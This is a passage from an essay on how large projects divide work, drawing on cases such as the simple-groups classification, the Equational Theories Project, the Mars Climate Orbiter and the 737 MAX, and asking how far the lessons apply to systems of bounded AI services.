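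The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg think this kind of dependence creates a problem for authorship, because we usually expect an author to be able to vouch for a paper. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge* summarizes their argument, people in radically collaborative research must rely on local expertise and on context-dependent judgments that no rules can settle in advance. These judgments may involve values, such as how much worse a false alarm is than a missed effect. The collaborators may have made them differently, so nobody can defend the entire result from a single point of view.

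Their worked examples are climate science and medical trials at many sites. *Against Authorship*, a page from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, extends the worry to high-energy physics. The extension seems reasonable, though physicists have an unusually strong check. ATLAS and CMS use different detectors and analyse their data separately, and both found the Higgs boson. If a local judgment in one experiment had created a false signal, the other would probably not have seen it. Their agreement gives physicists good reason to believe the result even if no author can vouch for every step. The check would not catch a mistake that both teams shared, such as an error in a theoretical calculation.

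### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians can't check a result with a second detector, as physicists can. A proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem, however many other steps are correct, so large collaborations in mathematics are a severe test of whether the separate parts form a complete result.

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers can't be broken down into smaller factors. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions (27 by another count). According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the proof takes up tens of thousands of pages in several hundred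 articles, which about 100 authors published mostly between 1955 and 2004.

The parts were large. ETSU's *Simple Groups*, a set of university course notes, mentions a 255-page paper from 1963 by Walter Feit and John Thompson that filled an entire journal issue, and another result that took Thompson six papers and 410 pages. A mathematician could work on one case without mastering all the others, but the work was far from routine.

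According to Ronan, a mathematician who worked on related groups, Daniel Gorenstein was the first to propose a plan for the whole classification of finite simple groups, and he helped steer the project afterwards. He presented the plan in lectures in 1972. Mathematicians had already been working on parts of the problem for years, so he was partly organizing existing results and partly identifying what remained.

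The logic of the proof made separate work possible. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest simple group missing from the list. All smaller simple groups would be on the list, so anyone studying the missing group could assume that any smaller simple group found inside it was already known. Mathematicians sorted the possible missing groups into cases by their internal structure and worked on the cases separately, trying to show in each one that the group was on the list after all.

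This arrangement also made gaps serious. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, but the case of quasithin groups, which are small in a technical sense, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. The proofs of other cases assumed that everything inside the groups they examined was already on the list. An unknown quasithin group could have been part of larger unknown groups that those proofs would have missed, so the theorem had no complete proof until somebody settled the quasithin case.

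Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the original classification, and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. They wrote a new proof rather than trying to repair Mason's manuscript. For about twenty years, most mathematicians had relied on a theorem whose status only a few specialists could judge. Alma Steingart documented this history in 2012, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use it in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023) to ask what it means for a group of people to know that a theorem is true.

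The people who understood the whole proof also worried about who would understand it later. Ronan writes that Gorenstein began revising it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon so that it could withstand scrutiny by future generations. Gorenstein died in 1992. The blogger pqnelson describes this second version as still in progress and expects it to take about 7,000 pages. A few other mathematicians have been working on a third version that uses a different main method.

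### The Equational Theories Project

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, partly to see whether software could make large collaborations easier to check. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the project ran. The organizers chose a problem that suited crowds and computers, so its success can't show that most mathematics would divide as successfully.

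The problem concerns magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a third. Addition is an example, but the operation doesn't have to follow any rules. An equational law is a rule it might follow, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means the order doesn't matter. Bolan and colleagues listed the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for each pair, whether every magma that obeys one law must also obey the other. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

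A single example can show that one law does not imply another. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y. Swapping x and y never changes the result, but regrouping can. Averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

The same magma can refute many other implications. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes 459,400 implications. A computer search through all magmas with up to four members found 524 that together refuted 13,632,566 implications, or about 98% of the 13,855,357 false ones.

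Proving some implications also establishes others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the operation in both laws of a true implication gives another true implication. Participants needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the more than eight million true implications. Together with 586,925 refutations, these proofs determined all 22 million answers.

More than fifty people took part. The organizers posted tasks, volunteers claimed them, and software let only one person claim each task. Many volunteers also started their own investigations without asking for approval. By 16 October, only 362 implications remained unknown, less than 0.002% of the total, but settling and checking everything took until April 2025. Perhaps two dozen of the refutations needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months, and several contributors wrote its formal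 proof, which is over 4,000 lines long.

Each task had to produce either a proof or a counterexample, but nobody had specified in advance which methods to use. A volunteer who joined late introduced a technique that the first participants hadn't known about, and it helped with some of the harder questions. Language models played a small role, mostly writing code for the project's display tools. Bolan and colleagues found older theorem-proving programs much more useful than the language models then available to the public.

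Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, handled much of the integration. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, but nobody could have done that for 22 million results. With Lean, the organizers could accept a proof from a stranger or a program without first deciding whether to trust its source.

But Lean only checks whether a proof establishes the statement that somebody typed in, not whether that was the right statement. It also can't stop a faulty script from producing thousands of useless conjectures that waste volunteers' time. At the time of the 2025 paper, programs other than Lean still did the last step, extending the checked results to all 22 million pairs. Bolan and colleagues therefore compare the maintainers to the senior researchers on a large experiment, who have to "understand the big picture" and make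 technical decisions. The maintainers also made mistakes. For example, they developed a theory of free magmas before noticing that Lean's library already had one, and by then switching wasn't worth the effort.

The participants also studied finite magmas separately. As of December 2025, they had settled every implication for these except one and its mirror image. They suspect it is false, but most of their methods can't refute it. Dividing the work had isolated this question precisely, but nobody knew how to answer it.

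### How far did the planners look?

| Project | Who chose the split | Who understood the whole | How narrow the jobs were | Who changed the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Scientific committees and Groves | Groves in outline; Los Alamos leaders for the bomb | Very narrow at the plants, broader for scientists | Oppenheimer and Groves |
| Apollo | NASA's managers and engineers | Programme managers, through reports and change boards | Narrow for most contractors | NASA's managers |
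| CERN experiments | The collaborations, following the physics | Nobody in detail | Usually one device or part of an analysis | The collaborations, by negotiation |
| Simple groups | Gorenstein, building on earlier work | Gorenstein, Aschbacher and a few others | One case, though a case could take years | Aschbacher and Smith, then the authors of new proofs |
| Equational theories | Mostly the list of laws, with tasks from the organizers | The maintainers, in outline | From one implication to a whole new method | Volunteers and organizers |

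In the bomb project, Apollo and the classification, identifiable people planned across the whole project. They knew enough to see when a result in one part required different work in another, or to bring together people who could see it, but they did not know everything their colleagues knew. Groves could not have calculated how neutrons behave in water, and Low didn't need to understand every circuit in the Saturn rocket. At CERN, many people did much of this work through a network of committees and meetings, and their planning still covered the whole experiment.

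The equational project needed the least planning of this kind because it started with a complete list of questions and an easy, reliable test for every answer. Lean could check each answer separately, much as the click in Simon's faulty safe lets a burglar set one dial without knowing the other nine. Apollo's engineers had no such test. They could check parts on the ground, but some interactions appeared only in flight, so they needed people to anticipate them. The classification had a clear goal, but until recently there was no practical way to check a proof of that size by machine, so mathematicians had to rely on a small number of experts.

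Checking could replace an understanding of the whole project only when someone had first worked out what to check. Oak Ridge's officers checked the total amount of uranium against the wrong limit. The Apollo 13 reviewers checked the tank many times without comparing its switches to the new voltage. If Lean's users had entered the wrong definition of a law, Lean would have accepted correct proofs about the wrong thing. A good checker greatly reduces the number of people who need to understand the whole project, but none of the projects in these cases managed without any such people.

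Someone who sees a whole project is still planning over far less than the whole world. Gorenstein's plan covered every finite simple group, an infinite collection, but it did not involve governments or money. Tao and his colleagues had to recruit volunteers and keep the software running, but neither task required much influence over other people. Apollo's managers had to consider more, including factories, universities and a budget that Congress could cut. But President Kennedy had set their goal and deadline, and a team choosing between routes to the Moon did not have to consider whether NASA should acquire more political power.

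Groves came closest to planning over the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, he ran his own intelligence and surveillance organizations at home and overseas, outside normal military channels. He also chaired a trust that the American and British governments set up in 1944 to gain control of uranium supplies abroad, including in the Belgian Congo. Gaining resources and watching rivals would help with many goals besides building a bomb, so some people at the top of the project were pursuing instrumental strategies. The soldiers who ran the computing machines had no part in this, and neither did most of the scientists. Feynman recalls the mathematician John von Neumann advising him that he didn't have to be responsible for the world he was in.

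Other people enforced limits on Groves's authority. He answered to the secretary of war and the president, who could change his goal or end the project. After the war, he supported a bill that would have given the armed forces a larger role in atomic energy, but Congress created a civilian commission instead. He handed the project over to the commission at the start of 1947.

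## What is lost when the parts are put together?

The officers at Oak Ridge and the reviewers of Apollo 13's oxygen tanks missed dangers in how one group's work fit with another's. When work is divided, two teams may make different assumptions about their interface, or a danger may arise only when several parts act together, so that no team treats it as its own. People may also keep trusting an interface after it no longer suits the product. Some researchers believe that large, divided groups also come up with fewer new ideas.

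### A number in the wrong units

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. Spinning wheels kept the spacecraft steady, but sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar panel made them build up momentum. Small thrusters fired from time to time to let the wheels slow down, and each firing nudged the spacecraft off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's path.

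NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a file of thruster data supplied to its navigators. The interface specification called for newton-seconds, the metric unit for a force multiplied by the time it acts, but the program that produced the file used pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the small errors added up over nine months. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Calculations after the loss put the actual closest approach at 57 kilometres, which was below the minimum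 survivable altitude of 80.

The specification was correct, and the people on both sides of the interface could have read it. A number in the wrong unit looks just like a number in the right one, so to catch the error somebody had to compare the file with the specification or with the spacecraft's real motion. NASA found several occasions when someone nearly made this comparison. For the first four months the file had formatting errors, so the navigators made their own estimates from emails about when the thrusters were firing. Within a week of starting to use the corrected file, in April 1999, they saw that its figures were too low. They had trouble finding out why because they tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows motion toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters were pushing mostly sideways.

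The spacecraft also calculated the nudges itself, in the correct units, and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch, after the design reviews and ground software tests, and they assumed that the spacecraft resembled an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical. Engineers had planned to turn the Orbiter over once a day to cancel the effect of the sunlight. They later decided this was unnecessary and dropped the plan without telling the navigators, who therefore had no reason to expect so many firings. When the figures disagreed, the navigators sent emails instead of filing the formal reports that would have obliged someone to resolve the problem.

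In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an announcement from the same month, an official blamed NASA's systems engineering and its checks rather than the original error. The board's findings support him. According to SpaceNews, they included a failure to consider the mission "as a total system" and the lack of a complete end-to-end test of the navigation software. Such a test would have required only a thruster firing of known size and someone to check whether the navigators' program gave the right answer.

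### Software that nobody assessed as a whole

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

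Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely make, and let it move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The software still relied on one angle sensor at a time.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, uses internal emails and interviews to show what different people knew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of this work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

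| People | What they knew or asked | What they lacked, or what came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's stability and control engineers | In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and rated the result catastrophic | Six internal documents repeated the finding, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA |
| A Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA | Asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 raised its repeated activation | Colleagues decided that neither problem required a redesign |
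| Michael Teal, the chief project engineer | Approved MCAS and its later expansion | Did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second test |
| The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Had Boeing's assurance that it operated far outside normal flight | Did not know that Boeing had approved the expanded version a few hours earlier |
| Most airline pilots | Knew the procedure for a tail that moves without command | Did not know that MCAS existed |

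The danger came from the combined effects of a false angle reading. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway tail, a familiar emergency, and respond within about four seconds. But the false reading that activated MCAS also set off a warning that shakes the control column, and it put wrong speeds and altitudes on the displays. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which the committee quotes, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once. Boeing's engineers and pilots did discuss a false reading at a meeting in June 2016. They noted that other systems would react too, that MCAS was small in comparison and that it needed no redesign. The other warnings reassured them, although those warnings would make an MCAS activation hard to recognize.

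The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes the same gap. It found that each of Boeing's system teams both designed its own system and assessed its safety, and that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. The safety analysis was scattered over several documents, and parts of it came from the previous 737. The assumptions about pilots had been more reasonable for that plane because a false angle reading could not set off MCAS.

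Money and secrecy also explain some of the gaps in the table, so Boeing's failure was not purely one of integration. In 2013, employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name. The size of the FAA's oversight office explains some of the gaps too, since it had 45 people and Boeing's certification organization had about 1,500. But these factors don't explain why Teal, who had every right to the information, lacked it. Boeing had even built a safer version of MCAS for an air force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

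### Interfaces that nobody questions

Teal's colleagues had put their doubts about MCAS into emails, but sometimes an interface has worked for so long that the people on either side have no doubts to report. *Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, examines this problem in the firms that made photolithographic aligners between 1962 and 1986. These machines shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer to print a chip's circuits.

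The industry went through five generations of aligner. In the first, the mask touched the wafer, which tended to damage both. Proximity aligners left a tiny gap. Scanners projected the image with mirrors, and then two generations of steppers projected it through lenses onto one small area of the wafer at a time. Henderson and Clark argue that engineers changed the individual components relatively little at each step. They changed how the components had to work together, which Henderson and Clark call architectural innovation. The leading firm lost its position at almost every step.

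| Generation | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Its share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt | 44% | None |
| Proximity aligners | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanners | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First steppers | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second steppers | Nikon | 70% | |

Kasper Instruments, another maker of contact aligners, illustrates how this happens. Its machines already separated the mask from the wafer briefly so that the operator could line them up. In 1973 the firm offered a proximity aligner, a machine that could also print with the two apart, and its engineers regarded this as a small extension of the old design. The gap in a contact aligner doesn't have to be exact, because it closes before the light comes on, but in a proximity aligner the quality of the whole image depends on it. Kasper had only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap,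 even though that mechanism now affected the optics.

Customers complained about the results, and Kasper's engineers blamed the customers' own processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a successful proximity aligner with a much better gap mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it a copy of their own. They knew the machine's components well but did not see why one of them now deserved so much more attention, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

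Henderson and Clark attribute this to how firms divide work. Firms in a new industry try many arrangements of the parts, so their engineers have to think about how the parts fit together. Once one arrangement becomes standard, firms form a group for each component, and the groups learn which questions to ask each other and which to ignore. This saves a great deal of effort. But a firm's knowledge of the whole product is then held in habits that nobody examines, and engineers who see a sign that the interface between components has changed tend to treat it as a fault inside one of them.

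We can't tell how common this is from one industry with a handful of leading firms, and historians of a failed company can nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. But the pattern was repeated, so bad luck or one incompetent manager is an unlikely explanation. The pattern also shows a drawback of good decomposition. Parnas advised designers to hide decisions from people who don't need to know them. Kasper's habits did this very effectively, which became a problem when everybody needed to know about decisions on the gap.

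### Do divided groups have fewer new ideas?

Kasper missed somebody else's new idea. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked for a more general loss of novelty in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Counting citations would not have shown whether novelty was lost, because people cite a paper heavily both when it opens a new subject and when it completes an old one.

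They used a measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had developed for patents. It compares three groups of later papers: those that cite a paper but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite only the references. The disruption score is the number of papers in the first group minus the number in the second, divided by the total. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a fresh start, and a score near −1 means that they treated it as a continuation of earlier work.

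Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. From teams of one to teams of fifty, the average paper fell by 70 percentile points in the disruption ranking, the average patent by 30 and the average software product by 50. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive. The pattern held when Wu and his colleagues compared papers by the same scientist. They also found that large teams cited more recent and more popular work, while small teams cited older work that few others had noticed.

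Team size is only a rough guide to how a team divides its work. Fengli Xu, Wu and Evans measured the division more directly in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), using 89,575 statements by scientists about what they had done on a paper. They distinguished leaders, who had directed the research and written it up, from members who had mainly collected data, run analyses or joined discussions. They then divided the number of leaders by the size of the team, so a team of ten with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2, and trained a model to estimate this ratio for over 16 million papers that had no such statements. Teams with a low ratio, where a few people directed many helpers, produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. The same person on a team of the same size did more disruptive work when the ratio was higher.

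This is weaker evidence against decomposition than it looks, because later research has cast doubt on the measure that gives the worst scores to teams in which a few planners hand out narrow jobs. A paper that cites more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them too, which lowers its score whatever its content. In *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation* (2025), Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli adjusted for such effects and found that the relationship with team size was very small, and that it reversed for papers with eight or more authors. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that a paper whose references are missing from a database automatically scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. They were criticizing a different study, about change over time,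 but missing references could distort any comparison that uses the index if they are more common in one group than another.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The search for the Higgs boson needed a large team because theorists had already said what to look for, whereas a vague new idea would not bring three thousand physicists together. Perhaps big, hierarchical teams form because a problem is already mature, and don't themselves make the work less novel. The results of Xu and his colleagues are harder to explain this way because they hold team size constant, but some of their conclusions still depend on the disputed index. There is reason to suspect a loss of novelty, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from the two wrecked aircraft.

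### Who watches the interfaces?

A firm can look for missing conversations between teams before anything fails. Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles did this for a large jet engine, the Pratt & Whitney PW4098, in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (2004). Each of the engine's 54 main components had its own design team, and six more teams worked on integration.

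The researchers first asked experienced engineers which components depended on which others. A component can depend on another that doesn't depend on it, so 54 components give 54 × 53 = 2,862 possible dependencies. The researchers then asked each team which other teams it had consulted on technical matters.

| | Teams consulted each other | Teams did not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identified a dependence | 349 | 220 |
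| Engineers identified none | 74 | 2,219 |

Most cells match, but 220 of the 569 dependences (39%) had no corresponding conversation. These gaps were more common where the components belonged to different subsystems of the engine, and where the dependence was weak. The 74 conversations that matched no listed dependence suggest that the engineers' list was also incomplete, or that some teams talked for no good technical reason.

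A gap in the table is not necessarily a mistake. The PW4098 developed out of earlier engines, so some teams could reuse an interface that already worked. Others passed information through a third team, and the engine flew despite the gaps. The method gives a short list of places to look, but somebody still has to decide which of the 220 gaps matter.

That decision falls to the system integrator. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt investigated what such a firm needs to know. They studied aircraft engine control systems, which regulate fuel flow, among other things, during the change from hydraulic and mechanical controls to digital ones. Engine makers bought much of this equipment from specialist suppliers, but patents and interviews showed that they kept doing research in technologies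 they had stopped manufacturing. This suggests that they needed more than a specification at the interface with their suppliers.

Brusoni and his colleagues give two reasons. Component technologies advance at different speeds, so a specification that balanced the parts five years ago may waste what one of them can now do. Engineers also can't predict some dependences until they try the parts together. Faster controls, for example, let a compressor run closer to the point where its airflow breaks down, which gives its designers new options. An electronics supplier might never think of this, and an engine maker without electronics experts might not realize that it could ask for faster controls.

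Keeping such experts is expensive, and most organizations don't watch everything. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016) to see whether links between people match the technical links in their product. In studies of firms and industries, they usually did. Colfer and Baldwin see this as a sensible way to save attention, because people talk mainly to those whose work affects theirs. But it becomes a trap when the product's structure changes and the organization's doesn't, as happened at Kasper. For industries where technology changes quickly, they favour partial mirroring, in which a firm makes only some of the parts but keeps knowledge of more of them, as the engine makers did.

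Open collaborative projects such as free software were the main exception. Their contributors often worked on closely connected code without belonging to the same organization or meeting each other. Colfer and Baldwin point out that everyone in these projects can see the shared code and test a change against it. Contributors can therefore look inside a part when its interface is unclear, which JPL's navigators could not easily do with the Orbiter.

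### Is integration a checklist?

If integration is a list of comparisons, it is a bounded subtask, or a set of them. The Mars Climate Orbiter is the best evidence for this view. Someone could have saved the spacecraft by spending an afternoon comparing one line of the file with the specification, without understanding how to reach Mars. NASA accordingly recommended an audit of all the data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin, a table for verifying every requirement and a check that everyone used the same units. Filling in Sosa and his colleagues' grid is also a finite job, and a clerk could do most of it by interviewing engineers.

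The board wrote these recommendations to protect a second spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land that December. It disappeared during its descent. Investigators concluded in 2000 that the most likely cause was another interface problem. The software was designed to switch off the engines when sensors in the lander's legs signalled touchdown, but the jolt of the legs unfolding high above the ground could produce the same signal. Engineers had seen this in tests, but the software specification didn't mention it, so the programmers had no reason to guard against it. The engines probably stopped about 40 metres up. Checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

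A longer list helps only up to a point, because there are too many combinations to review. The PW4098's 54 components form 1,431 pairs, which a patient team could review one by one, but they also form 24,804 groups of three and 316,251 groups of four. The 737 MAX crashes involved at least a sensor, MCAS, the cockpit warnings and the pilots, so a review of pairs might have missed the problem, and nobody can examine every group of four. People have to use what they know about how the parts behave to choose which combinations to examine. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly wrote, in the letter accompanying its findings, that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

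Aviation did have a rule that seems to fit the MAX: no single failure should cause a catastrophe. Boeing's engineers knew the rule, but they classified a wrong activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because they expected pilots to respond in time, so the rule didn't require a second sensor. The checklist worked as intended, but it relied partly on a mistaken judgment about how frightened pilots would respond in a noisy cockpit.

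So people can do much of the integration by following a checklist, but somebody has to keep revising it, and nobody can say in advance what that person will need to know. It might be how water slows neutrons, how sunlight pushes on a lopsided panel, or how long a pilot takes to recognize an unfamiliar fault.

Drexler's translator shows, though, that having wide knowledge is different from searching over every possible means. An engine maker that studies electronics is still trying to build an engine on a budget. The Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor had to think beyond one piece of software, but the question took one sentence and required no power over anyone. The engineer had no way to make sure that the people who could change the design took the question seriously.

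NASA tried to supply this for the Polar Lander. Besides its audits, the board wanted everyone on the team to be a sceptic and to pursue each concern until somebody had resolved it, "no matter what it takes". In practice this surely meant phone calls and awkward meetings, but the wording set no limit on time, resources or scope. The board asked for this because the project had been divided into bounded jobs, and nobody had been obliged to act on the navigators' worries.

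## How far does the comparison between human organizations and AI systems hold?

NASA's board could ask the Polar Lander team to pursue every worry because people notice things that nobody has assigned to them. Segrè spotted the dangerous tank at Oak Ridge, though his own work was on neutrons at Los Alamos. The finished bomb or aircraft therefore resulted partly from the division of labour and partly from what workers contributed beyond their assigned jobs.

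### What workers add to their job descriptions

Work-to-rule actions show what workers contribute beyond following the rules. In such an action, staff in a dispute with their employer do exactly what the rules require and no more. The political scientist James Scott gives two examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Paris taxi drivers have protested by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brings the centre of the city to a standstill. At Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, the work suffered when workers gave up the quicker methods they had worked out on the job and went back to the procedures written by the company's engineers.

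The written rules had evidently left out something the work needed. We can't tell from these protests how much was missing, because the protesters wanted to cause trouble and could choose the most obstructive reading of each rule.

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, found the same gap where there was no dispute. For *Talking about Machines* (1996), he followed technicians who repaired photocopiers in customers' offices. Their manuals listed error codes and the tests to run for each, so in principle a technician could fix a machine without understanding it. But the machines also failed in ways the manuals did not cover. In one case, a technician and a more senior specialist faced a copier whose error codes made no sense. They spent hours running it and telling each other about similar failures until they had an explanation that fitted. Technicians also swapped such stories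 over meals, so a discovery about one machine reached people who had never seen it.

Orr's technicians went only a little beyond the manual. To get one photocopier working, they examined more of the machine, asked more people and recalled more old cases. This is not open-ended plan search, and an AI service could in principle do it within a budget. But the service would need permission to depart from its instructions, which carries its own risk. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which workers may fail to adapt a procedure when they need to, or adapt it and get it wrong. A company that loosens its AI services' specifications to let them use judgment reduces the first risk but accepts more of the second.

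### A division of labour that nobody planned

Workers can also change how they divide their labour without anyone directing the change. Edwin Hutchins, who studies how groups think, was watching a navigation team on the bridge of a large navy ship when the ship's gyrocompass failed near harbour.

Close to land, such a team fixes the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors read the directions of several landmarks through sights, a recorder writes them down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. With a working gyrocompass, the sights show directions from true north. Without it, they show only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and somebody has to do a sum:

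true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + angle from the bow

Deviation is the error that the ship's steel causes in its magnetic compass, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north. Doing the whole sum for three landmarks takes nine additions. The first three terms (compass heading, deviation and variation) add up to the ship's true heading, which is the same for every landmark sighted at that moment. A team that works out the heading first needs two additions for that and one for each landmark, or five in all. This also gives the team a natural place to split the work between two people.

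*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) reports that the team searched rather chaotically for ways to do the arithmetic and share it out, then settled into a stable arrangement like one a good designer might have produced. Some of the response was deliberate, but the team divided up the thinking without reflecting on it, as each person adjusted to what his own part of the job seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the organization found the solution before any of its members did.

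This is good evidence that people doing bounded tasks can sometimes find a division of labour, since nobody on the bridge had to plan for the whole team. But the sailors had an easy problem of this type. Their goal was fixed, the sum had four terms, and they could spot a mistake when lines on the chart failed to meet.

The sailors also knew a good deal about each other's jobs. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, emphasizes this overlap and says that the way knowledge is spread through the team makes it robust when one component fails. AI services that saw only their own inputs would lack this overlap. To let them reorganize as the sailors did, a designer would have to widen each service's scope by showing it some of its neighbours' work.

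### Why do people divide work at all?

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far workers specialize. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit.

In their model, making a product requires a great many tasks, and all workers start out equally able. Someone who takes on fewer tasks has more time to learn each one, so each hour of work produces more. But every extra specialist raises the cost of coordination, through misunderstandings, shirking and people holding out for a larger share. A team should grow until the gain from one more specialist just covers the added cost.

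Suppose each member of a team of n people produces 10√n before coordination and loses n of that to coordination (these numbers are invented). Quadrupling the team then doubles what each person produces before coordination and quadruples what each person loses to it. The last column shows the result if workers learn nothing extra by narrowing their jobs.

| People in the team | Net output per person when specialists learn more (10√n − n) | Net output per person when they don't (10 − n) |
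|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 25 | 25 | −15 |
| 100 | 0 | −90 |

With gains from learning, the best team has 25 members. If growth in general knowledge raised the figure from 10 to 20, the best size would rise to 100. Becker and Murphy use this effect to explain why specialization has grown along with knowledge. They estimate that at most 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors by the time they wrote.

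Without gains from learning, the best team is one person. Becker and Murphy note that people should work alone if the benefits don't depend on team size and the costs rise with it.

AI systems may be closer to the last column than people are. A chemist who spends ten years on chemistry can't spend the same ten years on accountancy, but developers train a general model once, and every copy has the skills it learned. Extra training in one field can still improve a model, so specialization still helps, but the gain no longer depends on how much one person can learn in a lifetime.

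The economist Benjamin Jones bases his explanation on that lifetime. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. American patent records suggest they do both. Jones found that the age at which inventors first patented something rose by about 0.6 years per decade, while team size grew by about 17% per decade and inventors became less likely to switch fields.

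People also merge jobs when one person can learn both. Becker and Murphy point to the growing number of people with advanced degrees in both law and economics, who don't need to coordinate with a colleague from the other field. Joint training in medicine and economics is less common because a medical degree takes a much larger investment. This qualifies Drexler's remark that there would be little benefit in merging the work of chemists and financial managers. He is probably right about people, but part of the reason is the investment a second education requires, and a general model has already been trained in both fields.

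If human limits are the main reason for dividing work, aircraft companies divide it because nobody can learn the whole aircraft. Their success then shows that division is possible, but not that it is the best method for a mind without those limits.

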